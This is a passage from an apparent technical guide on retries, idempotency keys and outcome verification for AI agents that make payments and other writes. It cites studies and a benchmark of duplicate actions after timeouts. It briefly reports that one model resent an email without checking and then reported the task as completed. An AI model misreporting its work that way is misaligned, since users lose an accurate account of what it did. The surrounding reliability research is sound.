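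Writing the record after the payment instead would remove the false alarms, but a crash between the two would leave a payment with no record in the harness. The restarted agent would find an untouched row and pay Alex again. A false alarm requires only one extra request or one extra check of the payment list, which is better than paying him twice.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a procedure of this kind by crashing the software at chosen points and comparing its records with what had happened at a simulated service. The full version marked each action as in flight before sending it, gave the service a stable key, and checked with the service after a crash. In 200 trials with crashes or replayed requests, it never repeated an effect. Each of three simpler versions, which kept no such records, repeated one in 117 of the trials.

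Xu then removed parts of the full version to see what each contributed. Without the action records, the service's own protection still prevented duplicates, but none of the 170 relevant effects had a final entry in the software's records, and recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. With the records but without the check after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed an effect, the software couldn't determine that the action had happened. In the errand, keys keep Alex from getting $400, and the records and the check together let the agent find out that he has $200.

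The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. That slowdown would matter for a busy database but hardly at all for eight payments. The full version also could not close an action without stored evidence, so when Xu made the evidence store fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. These figures come from a single-author preprint that used one machine and one simulated service. Xu also recorded the model's proposals beforehand and replayed them unchanged, so the trials don't test what happens when a model rewords its request after a restart.

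A restart can also leave two copies of the agent running if the supervisor mistakes a slow process for a dead one. Both copies may then work on Alex's row. If they send the same key, the service pays him once. If the service doesn't support keys, the harness needs a way to ensure that only one copy may send. One option is a lease number that rises with each handover and is checked by the service or a gateway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes the key, which identifies the action, from the lease number, which identifies the worker currently allowed to perform it.

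### What a durable-execution system replays

Some harnesses leave the record-keeping to a durable-execution system, a workflow engine that saves a program's progress so that it can continue after a crash. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the engine records every external call and its result in a history while the program runs. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning and returns the recorded result of any call that already finished instead of making the call again. If Alex and two coworkers had received their money before the crash, the engine returns the recorded results for those three payments, and the program then makes the fourth.

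This works only if the program issues the same calls in the same order. A language model may not, so the harness should also record the model's responses and reuse them in the replay. If the harness calls the model again instead, the model may start with a different coworker.

According to Jiang and colleagues, three widely used engines, Temporal, DBOS and Restate, match calls to the history by their position in the sequence and don't compare the content. Suppose that after the crash the agent corrects Alex's payment in the program from $200 to $250. The engine finds a finished call at that position and returns the recorded success for $200, so the run completes without sending the missing $50.

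The history can't show the outcome of a call that was in progress when the program crashed. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, the documentation for its durable-execution software, describes two settings for such a step. Under the default, at-least-once, the software starts to record that the step has begun and runs it without waiting for confirmation. If a crash interrupts the step, the replay runs it again. Under at-most-once, the software waits until the start is recorded before running the step. If the step is interrupted, the software raises an error instead of running it again.

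Both settings apply to a single attempt. If the designer chooses at-most-once but leaves a retry rule in place, the interruption error can trigger another run of the step, and Alex gets another $200. For actions such as charging a card, AWS advises combining at-most-once with no retries. In one warning, AWS claims that the step then runs "exactly once end-to-end", which is too strong. The software may crash after recording the start but before sending the payment, and then Alex gets nothing. The combination ensures only that the step runs at most once, and if the run is interrupted, somebody has to resolve the unknown outcome.

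Even a single run of a step may send several requests if the client library inside it retries on its own. The setting controls what the engine records, but the payment happens in another service. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a runtime commit, which is a result stored inside the engine, from an external commit, such as a payment that another service has accepted. If that service ignores the step's identity, the engine's guarantees don't protect it.

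If the payment service accepts keys, AWS's default is the better choice. The program generates the key in a separate step, so that the engine records it, and then passes it to the payment step. A replay reuses the recorded key. If the program generates the key outside a step, each replay produces a new one, and the payment goes out twice. AWS also recommends treating a "duplicate request" error as a sign that the first attempt succeeded. That is usually right, but the harness needs to distinguish this error from the conflict that some services report while the first request is still running.

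### How retries multiply

A request to pay Alex may pass through four layers that can each repeat it: the model, the workflow engine, the harness and the client library that talks to the service. Each may have a sensible limit on attempts. But when a lower layer reaches its limit, the layer above counts one failed attempt and starts the lower layer again, so the limits multiply if the failure persists. With four attempts each at the engine, the harness and the client library, one payment can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. If the model then tries three more times, the total is 256.

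In the worst case, where the service pays every time and every reply is lost, 64 requests without keys would send Alex $12,800. Keys help less if the wrong layer creates them. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that its Ruby library retries automatically with an idempotency key, which makes the library's own repeats safe. But if a library creates a new key each time the harness calls it, the 64 requests carry 16 different keys, and Alex can still receive $3,200. Every layer therefore has to pass down the key from the intent record.

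Even when repeats are harmless to Alex, they may keep a struggling service from recovering. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of five layers that each try three times, multiplying the load on a failing database by 243. Amazon usually retries at a single point in the stack. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) is a little more permissive and suggests a limit of zero or one retry for services lower down.

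For an agent's writes, that single point should be the harness, because it holds the intent record.

| Layer | What it has to go on | Retries of a write |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The text of the last response | None; it can ask the harness for the status of a row |
| Workflow engine | A step that didn't finish | None after an ordinary error; after a crash, it restarts the harness's procedure, which begins with the intent record |
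| Harness | The intended action, its key, the exact request and the time of the first attempt | All of them, up to a fixed limit |
| Client library | Its own failed request | None |

Designers often have to switch retries off, because many libraries turn them on by default. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, its client libraries default to standard mode, which repeats failed requests, including those that end in a network timeout. Designers can leave these retries on for reads, where they are useful. For a payment without a key, they create duplicates that neither the model nor the harness can see, and Li found this arrangement to be one of the most harmful in the study.

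### Which errors the harness can repeat without checking

The harness should sort errors by whether the write could have happened, and only then ask whether another attempt might succeed.

| Response | Could the payment have happened? | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to the service | No, the request never left | Waits and resends |
| Too many requests (429) | No, if the service refuses before executing | Waits as long as the service asks, then resends |
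| Service unavailable (503) | Not in Li's sandbox; elsewhere it depends on the tool contract | Resends if the contract rules out execution; otherwise treats it as a timeout |
| Invalid request (400) | No | Returns it for correction, since a repeat would fail again |
| Timeout after sending, bare server error (500), gateway timeout (504) | Yes | Resends with the same key, or checks first |

Code that ignores this distinction is easy to find. The sample program in AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* repeats a POST request after both a 429 and a gateway timeout. A gateway timeout means only that an intermediary stopped waiting, so the payment may have gone through.

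The 400 row also has an exception. The Amazon Builders' Library article notes that a request may fail at one moment and succeed the next while a change spreads through a system. If the user has just added a coworker as a contact, the payment service may fail to find that contact for a few seconds. Repeating the request is safe because the service didn't execute it, and unlike most retries after a 400, it may succeed.

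A harness can make some timeouts unambiguous by timing the connection separately from the request. The article describes an Amazon system whose timeout of about 20 milliseconds also covered setting up a secure connection. Some calls timed out after each deployment because new servers had to set up connections first. When one timer covers both stages, a timeout doesn't show whether the harness had already sent the payment. Separate timers identify the attempts that failed while connecting, which the harness can safely repeat.

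Write requests should have generous timeouts. Amazon chooses an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and sets the limit at the response time that 99.9% of calls meet. At that rate, a task with eight payments has about a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of at least one unknown outcome even when the service is healthy. It is worth waiting longer for a payment without an idempotency key, because a false timeout means someone has to investigate whether it went through, while a read can be repeated with little delay.

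### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

When retrying, the harness should wait longer after each failure. This is called exponential backoff. The wait typically doubles each time up to a cap, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then 30 seconds before every later retry. The cap keeps waits reasonable, but the harness could still go on retrying every 30 seconds forever, so Amazon also limits the number of attempts.

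Jitter adds randomness to the wait before a retry. If a company has a thousand agents paying people through the same service, a brief outage can make them all fail together. With identical retry schedules, they also retry together and may overload the service again. In one common form of jitter, the wait before retry *n* is a random time between zero and the smaller of the cap and *b* × 2ⁿ, where *b* is the base delay. Most AWS client libraries now include jitter, according to a 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*. A harness that takes over retries from the library has to add jitter itself.

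Backoff and jitter reduce the load on the service, but they don't make an unsafe repeat safe, and spreading attempts out uses up more of the key's lifetime. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), the central check for payment systems is whether the longest delay the system can impose between two attempts fits within the time the service keeps the key. Four attempts with 30-second timeouts and waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds take just over two minutes, well within the half hour that monday.com allows. But if the harness crashes after the first attempt and restarts 40 minutes later, the key has expired. The designer therefore has to count delays from restarts, queues and pauses for approval, which seldom appear in the same settings file as the backoff.

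A limit on attempts per payment still allows many retries if a thousand agents reach it at once. A retry budget limits the total. Amazon uses a token bucket, in which each retry takes a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. Clients can retry freely during a brief fault, but in a long one they soon run out of tokens and can retry only at the fixed rate. Another kind of budget limits retries to a share of all requests, say 10%, so that even a complete failure adds only a tenth to the load. If the budget runs out during Alex's payment, the harness should leave his row marked as unknown rather than failed, because the payment may have gone through.

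A circuit breaker goes further and blocks all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold, then lets some through later to test whether the service has recovered. In its Builders' Library article, Amazon prefers the token bucket because circuit breakers can considerably lengthen recovery and give a system a second mode of behaviour that is hard to test.

Agents that make payments still have a reason to use a breaker. A request that the breaker blocks never leaves the harness, so its outcome is certain. If Alex's payment and the next one both time out, a breaker that opens at that point leaves two payments in doubt instead of eight. It should block only new writes, though, because the harness still needs to read the payment list to find out what happened to the two payments it has already sent.

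## Finding out whether an earlier attempt took effect

When a payment times out and its key is still valid, the harness can resend the stored request without knowing what happened to the first one. This section covers the other cases, where the service doesn't support keys, the key has expired, or the aim is to learn the outcome without sending another write.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe "unknown" as a state of the calling software, not of the world. They list three ways to guess wrong. If the harness pays again, Alex may end up with $400. If it marks his row as paid, he may have nothing. If it claims a refund, it may take back $200 that he never received. They count claiming a refund without checking whether the original payment happened as an error, even if the refund turns out to be right, but they accept a refund tool that checks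 first.

Databases that share a transaction run a recovery protocol, which eventually settles an outcome left open by a crash. A payment app runs no such protocol with an agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the harness finds it out by means that the app provides. The procedure is:

1. Mark the row as unknown and block any other payment for the same debt.
2. If the service allows it, look up the attempt by its key or operation number.
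3. Otherwise, read the state that the write should have produced, such as the list of payments, and compare it with the intent record.
4. Answer yes, no or unknown.

"Yes" means that the payment exists with every intended detail. "No" means that it hasn't happened and no longer can. Any other result, including a failed read, is "unknown". Mansoor and colleagues use the same three values in their verifier, the function that checks the result of a write, but their "false" means only that the intended result is missing at the moment. This weaker meaning causes a problem later in their algorithm.

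### What a good lookup can tell the harness

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service for US banks, has different codes for payments that would all be missing from a list of completed payments. According to *Bank rails*, the developer documentation of the bank Cross River, one code means that the message does not exist and the sender can resend it under the same ID. Another means that FedNow did not process the original and the sender should resend it under a new ID. A third means that the payment is still in progress.

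The advice for the third code is to "retry after timeout clock has elapsed". That presumably means repeating the status request, but a model could interpret it as permission to pay again. The harness should therefore translate such codes into yes, no or unknown before passing them to the model.

A lookup needs an identifier that the harness already has, so an operation number or task handle that was in the lost reply doesn't help. The Model Context Protocol's standard hints have no field for such a lookup.

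Banks also keep a separate status for payments they can't resolve. In Cross River's *Request and response codes*, an outgoing payment that received no response can have the status "ResearchRequired", and a person then decides whether to cancel or complete it. The banking software in Oracle's *Non-Receipt of status message pacs.002* moves a payment to a pending queue if no status message arrives in time. Staff can resend it from there with identical content, marked as a duplicate. If the status message arrives later, the payment leaves the queue automatically.

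### Checking every intended field

A $200 payment to Alex in the payment list may be for last month's dinner. Before the harness concludes that the earlier attempt took effect, it has to match the entry against the intent record by recipient, amount, date and purpose, or preferably by an identifier it attached to the payment.

Checking only that a record exists also misses incomplete writes. One of Mansoor and colleagues' test tasks is to record an invoice. A service might create the row but fail before filling in the amount, and a check for the row alone would pass. Their postcondition, the statement that must be true after a successful write, therefore requires the row to exist and hold the right invoice number and amount.

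Someone has to write a postcondition for each kind of action, and it is easy to leave something out. Another task in the paper is to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message. The postcondition printed for that task checks the customer's status and activation time but not the message, so it would be true even if the agent sent no message or sent two. For anything that should happen once, the check should count matching records instead of stopping at the first.

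A check can also be too strict. If it compares the payment note word for word and the app shortens long notes, the check will miss a payment that went through, and the harness may send another. The comparison should leave out fields that the service may reformat.

The harness should read the history as well as the current state. If Alex received $200 and sent it back, the balance is the same as if he had never been paid, even though the write took effect. The billing tool in Li's sandbox helps because its list of charges includes refunded ones.

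*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) offers some evidence that checking postconditions makes agents' reports more accurate. Over 144 matched pairs of runs, checking reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points. In the 27 pairs where only part of an effect had happened and the response overstated it, the reduction was about 52 points, though with so few pairs the 95% interval runs from 26 to 78. One GPT model did not improve because it already avoided incorrect claims.

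### Checking a batch row by row

Suppose the agent pays all eight coworkers in one call, the call times out, and the payment list then shows five payments of $200. One of the five may be from last week, and the service may not have processed the payments in the order requested, so the list doesn't prove that the first five coworkers were paid. The harness has to look for each of the eight payments separately and record a result for each.

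Suppose a read returns rows for Alex and three others from a batch of eight. Those four rows were inserted, but the absence of the other four doesn't yet show that they failed, because the service may still be working through the batch. In Li's sandbox, the database tool inserts rows one at a time and keeps the earlier ones if the request fails midway. A read during such a batch may return only some of the rows, and resending the missing ones then would pay some people twice.

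A success response to a batch needs the same check. Mansoor and colleagues note that a service may return the ordinary success code after applying only some of the changes.

### Why "not found" may be false

Sometimes the search misses a payment that is there. In Li's sandbox, a record matches only if every search term occurs somewhere in its fields. A model that searches for "Alex dinner reimbursement" finds nothing if the note reads "team dinner". A list of recent items can also mislead. In one of Li's recorded runs, an agent looked for a missing post among the latest five, which would not have been enough on a busier account.

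The harness can avoid most of these misses by fetching all payments to Alex since the first attempt and comparing the fields in code. It can also run the same query for a confirmed payment. If the query misses that one too, then finding no payment to Alex isn't evidence that the first attempt failed.

The payment may also have gone through but not be visible yet. This delay can differ between two ways of reading the same service. In Li's sandbox, a new ticket can take two minutes to appear in the search index, but the list of recent tickets shows it immediately. The designer should choose the more current read where there is one, and otherwise have the agent wait until the delay has passed.

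Finally, the request may still be in flight. No choice of search or list helps then, because there is no payment to find.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of retry decisions after timeouts, bases its scoring on this ambiguity. A weak "not found" fits three possible hidden states, which match Li's absent, late and committed. Paying again without a key is right if the first payment is absent, but creates a duplicate if it is late or committed.

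### Why reads alone cannot settle it

Li proves that no method of rereading, whether more often or after a short wait, always gets around this problem if there is no known limit on how late a request can take effect.

Take a payment without a key that times out at time *t*₀, and compare two worlds. In the absent world, the service never executes the request. In the late world, it executes the request at *t*₀ + *δ*. A policy is any rule that chooses the agent's next step from what it has observed so far. Suppose that some policy always gets Alex paid in the absent world within a time *T* after the timeout. Then there is a late world in which the same policy pays him twice. The proof has four steps:

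1. In the absent world, the first request will never pay Alex, so the policy must send a second payment at some time *t*ᵣ, no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
2. Choose a late world in which *δ* is greater than *T*. Up to *t*ᵣ, the original request has not executed, so every read returns the same result as in the absent world.
3. The policy chooses its steps from what it observes, and its observations are the same in both worlds. It therefore sends the second payment in the late world too.
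4. At *t*₀ + *δ*, the service executes the original request. Alex now has $400.

Li's version requires *δ* to be greater than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the visibility lag. This condition is safe but stricter than the argument needs.

For example, an agent might read the payment list every minute and pay again only after ten empty reads. It pays Alex twice if the original request takes eleven minutes. If it waits an hour instead, it still pays twice when the request takes longer than an hour. Randomizing the decision to pay again doesn't help either. A policy that pays again within *T* in 70% of runs in the absent world leaves Alex unpaid in the other 30%, and it still creates a duplicate payment in 70% of runs in the late world.

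Consistent with the proof, an agent can avoid duplicate payments by never retrying, but Alex then goes unpaid if the first attempt didn't take effect. The designer must either give up one goal, avoiding duplicates or ensuring that Alex is paid, or get something more than reads from the service.

A person can help only if they know more than the agent. A user looking at the same payment list is in the same position as the agent, but someone at the payment company may be able to see that the request is still in a queue. A cancellation would also settle the matter by ruling out a later effect, but only if the service confirms it. Trofimov and Novikov note that cancelling a task in the Model Context Protocol only asks the server to cooperate and undoes nothing.

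### Waiting for the in-flight bound and the visibility lag

The proof depends on *δ* having no known limit. If the service guarantees an in-flight bound Δ, the longest time after sending at which a request can still take effect, the harness can wait until

*t*(sent) + Δ + *λ*

and then read. By that time, any payment that was going to happen has happened and is visible. If the payment is on the list, the answer is yes. If it isn't, the answer is no, and the harness can safely send it again.

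Suppose a payment app guarantees a bound of 90 seconds and a visibility lag of at most two minutes, and the harness stops waiting for a response after 30 seconds.

| Time | What happens or may happen | What an empty payment list means |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The harness sends Alex's $200 | |
| 12:00:30 | The harness stops waiting for a response | Unknown; the request may still be in flight |
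| 12:01:30 | Last moment at which the payment can take effect | Unknown; a payment may be there but not yet visible |
| 12:02:30 | Two minutes have passed since the timeout | Still unknown |
| 12:03:30 | A payment made at 12:01:30 is now visible | No; the harness may pay again |

The two-minute lag begins when the payment takes effect, which may be a minute after the error. An agent may instead count the lag from the error, as agents in Li's experiments often did. In the 12:02:30 row, that agent would read an empty list, pay again, and see two payments a minute later.

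The harness also has to start counting from the same event as the service's bound. Li's formula counts from the timeout, while the waiting policy in Li's experiments counts from sending. Counting from the timeout when the bound runs from sending only wastes 30 seconds, but counting from sending when the bound runs from the timeout makes the harness read too early.

The harness must time the wait from the last moment any copy of the request could have been sent. If the client library resends the request after 20 seconds, the wait starts again at that point, which is another reason to turn off library retries. If a crash left an intent record unfinished, the harness can count from the restart, provided the old process has stopped.

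If the harness pays again at 12:03:31 and that request also times out, it has to wait another three and a half minutes.

Few services publish such a bound, according to Li, and none of the tools in the sandbox has one. FedNow is an exception, with a payment clock that triggers 20 seconds after the timestamp in the sending bank's instruction, according to the Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered*, so a payment settles or fails instead of staying in process indefinitely. This bound covers only the part of the payment between banks. If a payment app holds Alex's request for ten minutes before its bank creates the instruction, the 20 seconds don't start until ten minutes after the request. The designer needs a bound from the service the agent calls, and that service could provide one by refusing any request older than a stated age.

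If no maximum delay is published, a designer has to guess one. In Li's test, where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a wait based on a one-hour maximum was long enough in only 82% of cases. A long wait makes a duplicate less likely, but if the list is empty afterwards, the outcome is still unknown.

### When another attempt is justified

Liu and colleagues combine keys and evidence in one rule. Let *a* be the proposed retry, *o* what the agent has observed and *c* the tool contract. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of all worlds that fit both. Then

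AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*): [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt is terminal and effect-free. "Terminal" means the attempt has ended and cannot take effect later, and "effect-free" means it has not already taken effect.

The rule should apply only when at least one possible world fits the evidence. If the evidence is contradictory, no world fits it, so any claim about every world that fits is automatically true, and the rule would permit any retry. If a lookup shows Alex's payment as "never received" but the payment list shows it as complete, the harness should report the contradiction and not pay again.

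Suppose that Alex and two other coworkers, Bea and Carlos, each use a different payment app, and that all three payments time out.

| Payment | What the harness knows | What the first attempt may have done | May the harness pay again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | The first request carried a key that the app keeps for 24 hours; ten minutes have passed; the payment list is empty | Ended without effect, still be running, or paid him unseen | Yes, with the same request and key |
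| Bea | The app has no keys but guarantees a 90-second bound and a two-minute lag; the list is empty four minutes after sending | Ended without effect | Yes |
| Carlos | The first request had no key; the app publishes no bound; the list is empty after four minutes | Ended without effect, still be running, or paid him unseen | No |

The harness has no more evidence about whether Alex's payment went through than about whether Carlos's did. It can retry Alex's only because the key prevents a duplicate payment. Once the key expires, the harness needs evidence that the earlier attempt has not gone through and will not go through later before it can try again.

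Bea's case depends on the time of the read. One minute after sending, the same empty list would have justified nothing.

In the first of the three cases, Carlos ends up with $200 if the agent pays again and nothing if it leaves the matter open. In the other two, he gets $200 from the first payment, so a second would bring his total to $400. Adding an idempotency key to the second request wouldn't prevent the double payment, because the first request had none.

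If the harness pays Carlos again, the retry breaks the rule even if he happens to end up with $200. Liu and colleagues score the decision by what the agent knew, and Lia and Dipta similarly flag an agent that repeats a write without checking, even if the repeat has no duplicate effect. This seems the right way to judge a design, since an agent that pays hundreds of people won't be lucky every time.

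The rule is strict because even a very unlikely world is enough to forbid a retry. That strictness suits a $200 payment, but a designer could reasonably accept the risk of sending a reminder email twice, since a second copy does almost no harm.

### The verify-before-retry algorithm, line by line

Mansoor and colleagues put reading and retrying into a wrapper around each tool call. It takes an action, a verifier, a key and a maximum number of retries, *N*. Applied to Alex's payment, it works as follows:

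1. Send the payment with the key.
2. Start a loop that runs at most *N* times, and get the response.
3. If the response is a success, return "success".
4. If it is a definite failure, return "failure".
5. If it is ambiguous, wait for the backoff period and run the verifier.
6. If the verifier returns true, return "success".
7. If it returns unknown, go to the next pass of the loop.
8. If it returns false, send the payment again with the same key, then go to the next pass.
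9. When the loop has used up its passes, return "failure".

Lines 1 to 6 are sound if the verifier checks every intended field and the harness classifies errors correctly. Line 7 is also sensible because it sends nothing, so the next pass only waits and checks again.

The first weakness is in line 9. Mansoor and colleagues set *N* to 1. If Alex's payment times out and the verifier returns "unknown", the loop has used its only pass, so the wrapper returns "failure", although Alex may have his $200. Their wrapper also hides ambiguous states from the model, so the model may treat the payment as failed and start a new one. The wrapper should return "unknown" with the key and the time of sending.

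Line 9 has the same effect on a retry sent in the last pass. If the verifier returns false, line 8 sends the payment again, but with *N* = 1 the loop ends before line 2 can get the new response. As printed, the algorithm returns "failure" even when the retry has paid Alex. The actual program may handle this differently, but a designer who copies the printed version needs to add a final read of the response.

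The second weakness, in line 8, appears when the service ignores keys. If the original request is still pending when the verifier runs, the verifier finds no payment and returns false, so the wrapper pays Alex again and he ends up with $400.

Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that without keys "a small window" remains in which retries can create duplicates. Li's proof shows that this window lasts as long as a request can stay in flight, which may be hours. The fix is for the verifier to return unknown until both the maximum in-flight time and the visibility lag have passed, and to return false only after that. If the service publishes no maximum, the verifier never returns false because of an empty payment list, so line 8 doesn't run on that evidence.

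That repair needs a separate limit for checks. The printed loop counts both checks and retries toward *N*, so a single check uses up the whole allowance. Checks change nothing, so the harness can repeat them until the waiting time ends, while still limiting the payment to one retry.

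## How current agents behave when an outcome is unknown

Advice about timeouts and retries is common in the text language models are trained on, so a good model might already handle unknown outcomes well. Li tested this in LIMBO, the sandbox benchmark from the earlier sections, whose six services cover social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment.

Li wrote twelve types of fault and twelve types of task, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team. A fault affects one chosen write, and every model is tested with the same fault in the same simulated world. The agent can read, wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated operator for help, and it ends with a report listing any operations it is unsure about. Li grades each trial against an effect ledger, an accurate list of every change that took effect,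 which the agent never sees. The study covered 25,930 trials of nine models from five companies. Most trials used a minimal loop of model and tools, and the rest used one of three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or OpenAI's Codex CLI).

The study is a preprint, and Li plans to release the code and data only on publication, so other researchers cannot yet rerun it. The duplicate rates apply only to trials in which the fault occurred. Li did not measure how often real services deliver a request twice, so the 74% rate after redelivery can't by itself show how often agents make duplicate payments in practice.

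### How often agents repeat a write

Li classes six of the nine models as frontier: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, form a second group. Li left the ninth, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its trials.

| What the service did | What the agent received | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
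|---|---|---|---|
| Executed the write, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed the write, but returned a misleading error | Server error (500) | 8% | 47% |
| Executed the write 90 seconds after sending | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| Executed the write twice | Ordinary success | 74% | 75% |

After a lost reply, frontier models almost always check for the first write, find it and continue without repeating it, as the careful agent did in the Venmo case. They also retry when the first request never executed. In those trials, agents completed the task 99% of the time and duplicated a write only 0.6% of the time.

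A server error looks more like a plain failure than a timeout does, and agents more often treat it as one. In one trial, GPT-5.4 mini received a 500 error for an email that had been sent, sent it again without checking, and reported the task as completed. Across all the faults where an immediate read can show whether the action took effect, four of the six frontier models had duplicate rates of 0% or 1%, but Grok 4.7 had 11% and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 14%.

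Checking whether an action succeeded doesn't help while the request is still being processed. In one trial, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post, got a timeout, listed the latest posts, found nothing and published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent sent it. On the same task, GPT-6 Astra also read the list but then consulted the operator, and the task ended with one post. When requests took effect late, Astra had the lowest duplicate rate, 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest of the frontier group, 72%.

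All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the write created a duplicate, compared with 69% of the 297 that repeated it sooner. This doesn't show that waiting caused duplicates, because nearly all of the agents that waited were using lists that show new entries late, and they measured the delay from the error, so they still read the list too early. The quicker group probably also included more writes that carried a key. Of the 84 trials where the agent never repeated the write, 1% produced a duplicate.

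Redelivery produces no error for a model to react to, and every model in the table had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75% after it. The remaining quarter of the writes were presumably idempotent anyway or carried a key from the start.

### Where the model matters and where the contract does

Li sorted the faults by whether an immediate read can reveal what happened. A read can do so after a lost reply, a misleading 500 error or a partly finished batch, but not after a late commit or a redelivery. For each group, Li fitted a regression to predict which trials end in a duplicate, then divided its explanatory power among the factors that varied.

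| Factor | Share where a read can settle the outcome | Share where it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

Replacing a weak model with a strong one therefore helps a lot with lost replies but hardly at all with redelivery. The shares depend on which models are in the sample. In a separate experiment with only frontier models, the model's share in cases where a read can help fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%, because the models behaved similarly.

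Li added this split after registering the study's hypotheses. In the preregistered analysis, which pooled all the faults, the type of fault accounted for 56%, the contract for 36% and the model for 9%. A result from a later analysis deserves some suspicion because a researcher can choose the analysis to suit the data. But the result for late commits matches the prediction from Li's proof about reads, and a further experiment that changed only the contract also supports it.

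Li had also predicted that the harness would account for at least 10% of the explained variation. It accounted for 3% where a read can help and none where it can't. Duplicate rates ranged from 26% to 30% across the minimal loop and the three production harnesses. Token use varied far more. A trial in Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 12,000 in the minimal loop. Li gave every harness the same preamble and restricted it to the sandbox's tools where possible, so the finding doesn't cover a harness that replaces old steps with a summary or repeats writes on its own.

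### What changes when every write accepts a key

In the original sandbox, only the billing service and one of the social platforms accept idempotency keys. Li made a second version in which every non-idempotent write accepts a key, and the only other change was to describe the new field to the agent. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash ran in both versions.

Li also tested a guard, harness code that checks before allowing an identical retry and again after the visibility lag. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, blocks repeats it cannot check, and tells the model when an outcome is unknown.

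| Version of the services | Guard | Lost reply | Misleading 500 | Late commit | Partial batch | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few keys | No | 9% | 21% | 61% | 25% | 74% |
| Few keys | Yes | 0% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 74% |
| Keys on every write | No | 4% | 6% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| Keys on every write | Yes | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The guard alone resolves the faults that a read can settle but doesn't help with the other two. Keys alone reduce duplicates for every fault, cutting the overall rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of the trials with a fault, without being told to.

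After late commits, no retry that reused the original key created a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of these retries created a duplicate.

Li repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol in all four setups. When every write had a key, the duplicate rate was 0% in each setup. The test used ideal keys, and real services may offer weaker guarantees.

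### Waiting compared with keys

Li also tested waiting before checking, with several assumed limits on how long a request could remain in flight. The late request took effect either exactly 90 seconds after it was sent or after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours. The table shows exactly-once success, meaning that every required change happened exactly once and nothing unrelated was damaged, and the average simulated length of a trial.

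| Policy | Fixed 90-second delay | Delay of 40 seconds to two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent left to itself | 39% (2.9 minutes) | 34% (2.8 minutes) |
| Assume one minute | 43% (3.2 minutes) | 42% (2.9 minutes) |
| Assume two minutes | 99% (3.8 minutes) | Not tested |
| Assume five minutes | 99% (6.2 minutes) | 67% (6.1 minutes) |
| Assume one hour | Not tested | 84% (49.9 minutes) |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% (1.5 minutes) | 94% (1.5 minutes) |

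With the fixed delay, waiting two minutes did better than using keys. So if a service publishes a short, reliable bound on the delay, waiting that long is a good way for an agent to handle late commits, though it added about one minute per trial. Waiting still doesn't help with redelivery.

With the random delay, waiting an hour was still not enough in 16% of trials. Li also tested a hypothetical harness that could see requests in flight and waited only as long as necessary. It reached 99%, but trials took 19.5 minutes on average. Li chose the distribution of these delays, so the percentages would differ for a real service.

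### Hidden retries and missing instructions

To measure the harm from hidden retries, Li had the harness repeat timeouts, server errors and rate-limit refusals up to three times before the model saw a result. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The hidden retries also removed most of the advantage of a better model, as GPT-6 Sol dropped from 79% to 51% and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 48%.

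A team that didn't count duplicates could easily take this change for an improvement, because by that measure the agents still completed 100% of the tasks. They also made 6.6 tool calls per trial instead of 8.7 and took 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7. When the harness repeated calls only after errors that, in the sandbox, mean the call did not run (429 and 503), exactly-once success did not change.

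Every task in LIMBO ends with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Users rarely include such an instruction, so Li removed it and reran six of the models on matching trials.

| Faults | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A read can settle the outcome, frontier models | 4% | 7% |
| A read can settle the outcome, weaker models | 29% | 51% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
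| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

LIMBO's main figures are therefore probably too low for an ordinary instruction such as "send $200 to each of my coworkers". A harness could easily add the sentence to every task.

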